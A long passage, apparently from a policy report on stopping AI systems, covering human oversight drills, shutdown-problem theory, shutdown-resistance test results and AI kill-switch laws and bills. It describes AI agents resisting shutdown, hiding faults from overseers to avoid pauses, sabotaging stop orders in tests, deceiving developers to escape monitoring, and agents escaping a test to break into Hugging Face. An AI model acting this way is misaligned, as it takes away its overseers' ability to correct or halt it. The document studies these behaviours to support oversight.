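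Warnings about a particular case look more promising than general ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice was wrong in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice, based on the judgment of three AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The invented company could similarly highlight any payment to a new account. But a green light beside a wrong payment might make the clerk less careful than no light would.

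### The stop button at Davis station

An escalator's stop button needs no such display, yet nobody pressed the one at Davis station for more than twenty minutes while Steven McCluskey lay trapped. Indifference only partly explains this. According to Perez, two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on. They may not have noticed the button, or may not have known they were allowed to press it. Others may have assumed somebody else would get help, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. But a crowd doesn't always have this effect. Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts.

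After the video of the accident became public in May 2026, the transit authority began a campaign on its station screens. Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death* reports that the authority used the screens to show riders where the buttons were and tell them to press one in an emergency. On 31 July an escalator at the same station caught a woman's clothing. According to WHDH (2026), the person ahead of her pressed the button, and the woman hurt her hand.

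Two cases can't show that the campaign worked. Even if it had no effect, and riders pressed the button in just one of the two cases, the failure would come first half the time. The circumstances also differed. The first accident happened shortly before five in the morning, and in the second the helper was standing just ahead of the woman. Riders may have learned as much from news of McCluskey's death as from the screens.

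The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports a third case, in which passers-by stopped another escalator that June and the trapped person was unhurt. If the order of the three cases were random, the one failure would come first a third of the time. The authority would learn more by asking a few hundred riders to point to the nearest stop button and comparing the results at stations with and without the campaign.

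### Why trained people hesitate

Airline pilots know where their controls are and have practised using them. If an approach to the runway is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too high or too fast, airline rules require a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing and climb away to try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, has found that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

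Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so pilots learn from experience that they can usually ignore the rule. A go-around also uses fuel, delays passengers and has its own dangers. When trained professionals break a rule 97% of the time, the organisation should ask both whether the threshold is right and whether its staff are disciplined enough. The invented company faces the same problem, because most of its alarms are false and a clerk who ignores one will usually do no harm.

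Fear of blame makes people hesitate too. Suppose a clerk expects the same amount of blame for a needless stop as for a missed fault. If p is the probability of a fault, stopping reduces the clerk's expected blame only when

p > 1 − p, which means p > 50%

The company wants its clerks to stop the agent when p is above 10%. An alarm raises p to 15%, but a clerk who wants to avoid blame will leave the agent running, which is worse for the company. The clerk's threshold would fall to 10% only if a missed fault brought nine times as much blame as a needless stop. Threatening clerks more severely for missed faults might only encourage them to hide mistakes. The company would do better to promise in writing that nobody will suffer for pausing the agent in good faith, and to keep that promise the first time a pause proves expensive.

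### Responsibility without control

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that allow governments to use algorithms on condition that a person checks the results. Green objects that the policies assume people can do this reliably, when research suggests they cannot. He concludes that the policies make flawed algorithms seem legitimate without making them safe. He would instead require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before it uses an algorithm.

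Ineffective oversight also determines who is blamed. Perez describes the "liability sponge", a term coined by Elish and Hwang for a person who absorbs responsibility for a system without controlling it. Elish's related term, "moral crumple zone", compares that person to the part of a car designed to take the force of a crash. If the invented company had one clerk approve all 600 payments an hour, the clerk would have six seconds for each. After a loss, the log would show the clerk's approval, but not that the company had left too little time for a proper check.

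Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) offer a more hopeful view in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They say an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The clerk with six seconds can refuse a payment but has no real access to the information. A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of payments has the wrong incentive. Building on this work, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from the approvals they give, and that employers remove targets that discourage scrutiny.

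Green and Sterz disagree less than they seem to. A deployer could accept all of Sterz's conditions and still fail to meet them, as Green describes. The experiments partly support both views, since better information prevented many unsafe approvals but far from all. A deployer that relies on human oversight therefore needs to measure how well its own overseers perform.

### Checklists and tests of legal compliance

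The EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interrupt the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether this requirement is met.

An auditor could quickly and cheaply use a checklist to ask whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers would supervise the system for a set time while researchers measured whether they noticed errors and intervened correctly. Such tests require money and expertise, and their results may not apply elsewhere. Nobody has settled how often the tests should be repeated after the software or staff change.

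An arrangement can pass a checklist and still fail in practice. Davis station had a working stop button with the markings that the law requires. The 44 doctors had completed their training, but planted errors still misled them. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and an empirical test where its results are unclear. It would be safer to use a checklist only to establish that equipment, permissions and telephone numbers exist, and to test anything a person has to notice or do under pressure.

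The law also sets no pass mark. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Until regulators set a pass mark, a deployer can set its own based on how serious each error would be.

### Planted faults

The simplest test is to plant errors in the system's output and count how many the overseer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that an overseer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. Staff might then learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

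*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on the subject is either theoretical or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. A company therefore cannot assume that a published detection rate applies to its own overseers.

Suppose the invented company plants three wrong account numbers among the 480 payments a clerk checks in an eight-hour shift. The payment service automatically blocks these payments, so no money is lost if the clerk misses one. Over 20 shifts, the clerk misses 12 of the 60 planted errors, or 20%. The true miss rate could still be anywhere from about 11% to 32%. The planted errors need to be as rare and as subtle as real ones, because a clerk who finds one every few minutes will look harder than usual.

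The company should also count how often the clerk blocks a correct payment. Otherwise a clerk who blocked everything would get a perfect score. Exercises in stopping the whole agent need the same check, so some should present an odd but harmless pattern, such as a supplier that has genuinely changed banks.

### A drill for the invoice agent

Planted errors test whether the clerk notices a fault, but testing whether the company can halt the agent takes an unannounced drill. The company creates a fictitious supplier, sends the supplier's payment to an account the company owns, and has a colleague call to complain that the money never arrived. Only the person running the drill knows that it is a drill. The rest of the agent's payments are genuine and correct.

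| Minutes since the call | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The "supplier" reports a missing payment |
| 4 | The clerk finds that the money went to an unfamiliar account |
| 5 | The clerk has not yet decided, so the payment service pages the engineer |
| 6 | The clerk pauses the agent |
| 8 | The engineer sees from the bank's record that payments are still leaving |
| 10 | The engineer blocks the orders waiting in the queue |
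| 21 | No payment has left for 11 minutes, so the engineer confirms the halt |

The drill revealed a defect in the pause button, which did not block orders already in the queue. If the company had timed only the clerk's decision, it would have recorded a six-minute response and missed the defect. In a real fault, the company would have lost €10,000 after the call, or €16,000 if the engineer hadn't looked at the bank's record. Pausing the agent for 15 minutes cost €1,500, provided that the reviewers had approved the restart in advance.

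Drills are much better at finding defects than at proving that none remain. Suppose that the company repairs the button, runs ten more drills and halts the agent successfully each time. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of ten successes in a row is

(1 − p)¹⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 26%. Ten perfect drills are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%. At that rate, if each failure let a fault run for eight hours, the average cost to the company would be about €124,000 per fault.

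| Drills in a row without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence | Cost at €1,500 a drill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | €15,000 |
| 29 | 10% | €43,500 |
| 59 | 5% | €88,500 |
| 299 | 1% | €448,500 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if drills resemble real faults. Ten drills on weekday mornings don't show whether staff could halt the system on a Sunday night when the engineer is asleep. Staff may also learn to recognise a drill, or dismiss a real complaint as a drill. The company should vary the time, the people and the first sign of trouble, and nobody should ask whether it is a drill until the halt is confirmed.

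The company can test some parts of the procedure without pausing the agent. For example, paging the duty engineer once a week at a random hour would produce 59 results in less than 14 months. The company still needs a full drill to check whether the parts work together. When it changes the procedure or replaces the agent, it has to start counting again, because its earlier successes were with a different arrangement.

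## Accounting for systems that have reasons to avoid shutdown

Drills test the staff and the equipment on the assumption that the agent won't try to prevent the halt. An escalator never will, but an AI agent might, because it chooses actions that serve a goal and usually can't achieve that goal once it is switched off. If the invoice agent's goal is to pay as many invoices as possible, every pause is a setback. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't require a survival instinct, and words such as "prefer" describe only how the agent acts.

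Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on may serve one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. If the invoice agent also aims never to pay a wrong account, it may serve its goals better by halting when it is faulty. Whether an agent has a reason to resist shutdown therefore depends on all its goals and on how it interprets a stop order.

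### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off; or defer, by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, since the person knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who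 always decides correctly is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

The same calculation gives different results for a more confident robot:

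| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Deferring is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | e is below about 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11e | e is below about 18% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10e | Never (it ties with acting if e is 0) |

A confident robot has little to learn from the person, so even a modest rate of human error outweighs the benefit of asking. Sometimes the robot is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

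The fixed error rate is a simplification. In the original model, people err mostly when little is at stake, and they allow an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, the person wrongly blocks the +10 action 12% of the time but allows the −20 action only 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth 7.9 to the robot that is 90% confident, which is better than acting.

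### How unreliable overseers weaken the case for deference

For the robot that is 90% confident, needless stops reduce the value of deferring more than missed faults do. If the person refuses good actions with probability r and approves bad ones with probability a, deferring is worth 9(1 − r) − 2a. If the person approves everything, deferring is worth 7, the same as acting without asking. If they refuse more than about 22% of good actions, deferring is worse than acting, even if they catch every bad one.

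That doesn't mean the invented company should stop its agent less often. When any one of three reviewers may halt the agent after an alarm, about 60% of the stops are needless and 40% are right. An agent that shared the company's aims and had these figures would accept the stop, because continuing to run would cost €24,000 an hour on average, while pausing costs €6,000. If it ignored the alarm and the reviewers' decision, it would still estimate the chance of a fault at one in 500. Continuing would then appear to cost only €120 an hour, far less than the pause. Whether the agent defers therefore depends on whether it treats a stop order as evidence that it has a fault, and that fault may also distort how it weighs the evidence.

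Designers can't solve this by making the robot as doubtful as possible, because a robot that is too doubtful will defer when it should act. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being good and the person errs 30% of the time. A robot that puts the chance at 60% defers and gets 5.7 on average, but it would have averaged 7 by acting. Overconfidence can be worse. If the true chance is 60% and the person errs 20% of the time, a robot that believes the chance is 90% acts and averages −2, but it would have averaged 3.2 by deferring.

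Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has other ways to learn what the person wants, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's result that an agent with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even if its designers followed this approach.

The usual way of teaching AI systems what people want could create such wrong assumptions. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say they cannot compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that people forced to pick one may choose differently each time, which makes a rational person look unreliable. In their model, a system that is certain of what it has learned from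 such choices never defers to people.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent can also learn from experience to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing for that trip. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner values the outdoor work more.

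Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't prevent it from eventually learning how best to act without further interruptions. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choices, instead of an event in its surroundings. The agent must also learn in a way that ignores the override.

Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, respond differently when a person overrides a robot. Both value an action by adding its immediate reward to an estimate of what will follow. Q-learning bases that estimate on the best next action, so the forced action doesn't affect it. Sarsa uses the next action the robot actually takes, even if it was forced, so the robot learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Designers can correct Sarsa by substituting the action the robot would have chosen without the override.

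The proof assumes that the designers have rewarded the right behaviour and that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. It also requires the stop signal to fail sometimes during learning, because a robot that people always interrupted in the same place might never learn what to do there. The chance that the signal works approaches 100% only over time, which may be acceptable in a simulation but hardly in a payment system. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to "policy-search" methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers often train language models with such methods.

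A robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again won't prepare for a scheduled shutdown. If the shutdown is set for 2 am, the robot might start a long job at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

An agent may leave its stop button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to make them press it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running and try to cause it if it prefers to stop.

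For example, suppose the invoice agent values running at 10 and stopping at 0, and expects a 50% chance of being paused. Its expected value is 5 if it leaves the button alone, but 9 if it can reduce that chance to 10% by hiding misdirected payments from the clerk. If it preferred stopping, it might misdirect payments on purpose to get the clerk to pause it.

The theorem assumes that the agent ranks its options consistently, thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. It also assumes that the agent gives up nothing by interfering and doesn't object to the act itself.

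An agent that didn't care whether it kept running would have no reason to interfere with shutdown, but Thornley shows that such indifference is hard to combine with usefulness. Suppose an agent discovers facts and always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. It can discover zero to five facts in a short run or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If it values three facts in a short run and three in a long run equally, it must prefer four in the long run to three in the short one. It can therefore value the two runs equally in at most six of the 36 pairs. This result assumes that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them equally.

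A third theorem covers cases where an agent must give something up to interfere with the button. It shows that an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will in some cases also make sacrifices now to control the button later. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. Most useful work requires some patience, so designers can't rely on the need for sacrifice to prevent interference.

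Thorstad replies that these theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, and still drop it when its owner says so. An agent can similarly learn from a request to stop that continuing would be harmful, and if it cares about people's wishes, it will object to defying them. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained an agent to have a strong and general enough objection to interfering with shutdown. The theorems don't show that real agents will resist, but anyone deploying an agent needs better assurance than the possibility that it has good values.

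Another approach is to build an agent that has no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to collect as many coins as possible in the time they had, while choosing short and long games about equally often. He objects that such an agent gives up the extra coins it could collect by always choosing the longer game. That loss would be serious for an agent that has to decide how long to work, but it matters less for the invoice agent, because the company decides when it runs.

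### Ranking a stop above every other aim

Designers could also try giving the agent a large bonus for obeying a stop order. Suppose obeying is worth 1,000 points and each paid invoice is worth one. With 1,001 invoices waiting, the agent scores more by disobeying. An infinite bonus would prevent that, but infinity plus five is no greater than infinity plus three, so the agent's score would no longer distinguish better ways of working from worse ones.

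Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking the aims in strict order, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before the second. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the person's instruction about shutdown. It considers the invoices only to break ties, so no number of unpaid invoices can justify disobedience. If nobody has ordered a stop, staying on ranks first, and the agent has no reason to shut itself down either.

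The proposal assumes that the stop order is clear and that designers build the ranking in. An agent that had to learn the ranking from examples could get it wrong. For instance, if the examples mostly showed people wanting the system on and didn't record their orders, the agent might learn to prevent shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues don't explain how to build such a ranking into a language model, whose behaviour developers shape mainly by training. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a similar ranking that places deference and access to the off switch above the task. Nayebi's proposal allows for small learning errors, but its guarantee depends on the agent learning each aim accurately.

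Strict ranking is also safe only if the people and systems around the agent can cope when it halts. A pilot who switches off an autopilot, for example, must be able to fly the aircraft. The ranking also doesn't prevent the agent from obeying an impostor.

### Shutdown resistance in tests and incidents

Some models have interfered with shutdown in contrived tests. Perez cites rates of up to 97% for some models, even when they were explicitly told to allow it. Thorstad reports that clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance, although Perez notes that most models resisted more when told to allow shutdown in their standing instructions than when told by the user. A study cited by Perez found a much lower rate, about 16%, in benign scenarios. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of stop requests, depending on the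 type of computing work, and that the worst result for any one model was 11.7%. Perez found two resisting systems in 1,213 real incidents.

The tests show that resistance is possible and that it varies with the model, the task and the wording of the request. They don't show how often it happens in practice, partly because models may recognise a test and behave differently. The two real cases make up 0.16% of the incidents, but that isn't the rate of resistance either, because many of the other systems had no means of resisting and some probably never received a stop order. Successful resistance may also go unnoticed. Even a low rate would matter at scale, since if 1.4% of stop requests to 10,000 agents failed, 140 agents would keep working.

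A failure to stop does not prove that a model is trying to preserve itself. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, models' stated reasons for continuing included doubts about who had sent the request and a wish to finish the task, though these may not be the real causes. Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine. Others stopped too readily, including one that obeyed 26 of 32 false stop requests. The models that complied most often with genuine requests were generally also the easiest to stop with false ones. Most models complied more often when they could check the sender.

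The hypothetical company should therefore give its agent a clear stop instruction and a way to verify who sent it. A cooperative agent can then finish and record its current payment. At the same time, the company should block the agent's orders in the payment service, because that works whether or not the agent cooperates.

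## Assigning legal power to order a shutdown

A legal power to order a shutdown matters when the company running an AI system doesn't see a fault, or sees it and wants to carry on anyway. Few laws grant this power, and most leave the decision to the companies that supply or use the system. Where a public authority can act, it can usually take a product off the market but not directly halt a system that is already running.

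### Who may act under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for stopping high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, among several parties. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many applications.

| Who | Power or duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Must build a means of stopping a high-risk system and describe the oversight measures in the instructions | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
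| Overseer | May use the stop | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer | Must suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk, and tell the provider and the national authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| National authority | May order correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission | May require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | 2 August 2026 |

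A 2026 amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. The authorities therefore received their powers more than a year before they will have to enforce those duties.

Perez found no provision that lets a public authority use the stop button itself. An authority can stop a running system indirectly through a recall, which the Act defines to include "disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. This can be slow, because when a system breaks the rules, the authority may give the operator up to fifteen working days to correct or withdraw it, and acts itself only if the operator fails to. At €60,000 an hour, a fault like the invoice agent's would cost €7.2 million over fifteen eight-hour days.

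The deployer can act faster but has less information, because it usually cannot inspect the model and must judge the risk by monitoring the system against the provider's instructions. Someone harmed by the system may complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. The Act specifies who must notify whom after a suspension or a serious incident, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

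The duty to act can move to a company that is less able to carry it out. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, legally becomes its provider. The original developer must then cooperate with the new provider, but under the Act this mainly means helping to show that the system meets the rules, not helping to stop it.

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that ignores its request up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each provider decides whether its own model's risks are unacceptable.

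The Act does not list paying suppliers' invoices as a high-risk use, so the hypothetical company would probably have none of these duties. Its staff can halt the agent if the company's own rules authorize them to, and it can demand help from the bank or the cloud operator only if its contracts with them allow it.

### Emergency orders in Korea, Vietnam and China

Since 2020, Korean law has let the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The agency head can use this power whether or not the company has broken a rule or recognised the problem. However, the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company could receive a valid request and have no means of carrying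 it out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government would work in an emergency. No agency has to act first, so each could reasonably wait for another.

A second Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister, after an investigation, order a company to stop violating its safety duties. The law also funds research into how to implement the emergency shutdown, which suggests that that older power is far from ready to use.

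Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension. Systems already running when the law took effect have at least a year to comply. During that time, the authorities may ask for a suspension if they determine that a system could cause serious harm, even before an incident. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law he examined.

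Chinese rules for generative AI mainly target illegal content. Regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a problem or the circumstances are serious. Newer rules, in force since July 2026, cover AI services that imitate human interaction. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Few other laws require anyone to preserve evidence during a halt.

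### Seven of forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping it possible. They are the EU's AI Act, the two Korean laws, Vietnam's law, the two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. Of these, only the EU Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation.

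California's entry shows how little a "binding stop requirement" may involve. If a provider learns that a business has altered a licensed system so that the system can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The business must then stop using the system, but it keeps running for every other customer.

The count of seven in forty somewhat understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one gives 7 of 28. Another nine are technical standards or company commitments, which are rarely legally binding, and also leaving them out gives 7 of 19. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as the Texas vehicle code, which requires the state to suspend or restrict an unsafe driverless vehicle.

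The gaps in these legal instruments matter more than their number. No instrument in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that an AI agent runs on. None provides for halting a system at several points at once or specifies who may authorise its return to service.

Company policies don't fill these gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit in their frameworks to delaying or withholding a new model in some circumstances, but not to making sure a running model can be stopped. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "critical". It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued developing the model.

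### Reports without stopping powers

California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days to notify the Office of Emergency Services. From 1 January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours to notify an office within the Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

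Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. This criterion is usefully precise, but neither law lets the official who receives the report halt the model. According to Perez, neither law ensures that this official has the technical knowledge to respond.

The companion-chatbot laws have a similar gap. They require operators to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but do not require them to end the conversation. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have stopped the chatbot from replying after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a person working for the operator had reviewed the exchange.

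The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release, and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. In September the president and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that recommends four layers of controls and audits but contains nothing about halting a system. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and dismissed the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax".

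Britain also had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests models, and it tested Fable 5 before release. Such tests can supply evidence for stopping a model, but if the company disagreed with the findings, someone other than the institute would have to order the stop.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of these safeguards removed, only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

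On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The order reached the company at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios, cited by Perez, reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

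The order was an export-control measure that cited national-security authorities, but the government did not publish it or say which legal provision it relied on. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A company with such a check could have obeyed the order without cutting off its American customers.

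Anthropic also disputed the evidence behind the government's concern about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

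Outsiders cannot judge whether the order was justified, because the government disclosed no detailed case for it and Anthropic had a large commercial interest in having its own account believed. Anthropic later trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, which confirms that the bypass existed but not that it was dangerous.

The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, after the government validated the repair.

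If the invented company's agent had run on Fable 5 for eight hours each working day, it would have been idle for 12 days. At €6,000 an hour, the company would have lost €576,000 even though nothing was wrong with the agent. A second approved model would have prevented most of that loss.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the federal government a legal power specifically to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

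The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Academic, personal and non-commercial uses are exempt. A covered company would have to be able to take four measures:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
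- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident. A covered incident would be sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, or "loss of control", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

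Before acting, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order would be valid even if both objected, so the secretary effectively decides alone (a 1-of-1 agreement rule).

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its operating records, warn users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance by audit or inspection, a step the EU's rules do not require after a halt. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no switch of its own and no direct access to the company's servers. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. For a company at the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines at that rate would equal a year's revenue from the system.

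Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies a serious gap in the bill, which might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted its sponsors to introduce it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, but the attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines one form of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. Even if that argument succeeded, the bill might still not have applied because the model was unreleased.

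On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study would cause more delay. Tom Kean introduced a bill with the same name in the House on 24 September, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

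| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Last reported step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | In a House committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September; introduced in the House on 24 September |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of commerce | Introduced in the House in July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | Announced on 9 September |

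The Frontier Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore act before an incident, but the power applies to development. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding certain duties. According to a summary published in November, states could instead keep stronger protections.

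The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidelines on finding, identifying and monitoring AI agents. According to WLRN, the guidelines would also help organisations decide which uses to accept. The guidelines would not give anyone the power to stop an agent, but an official with that power would need to know which agents exist and who built them.

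California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and all the versions under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. An executive order directs state agencies, so a new duty on private developers would probably still need a statute.

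### Fast orders and fair process

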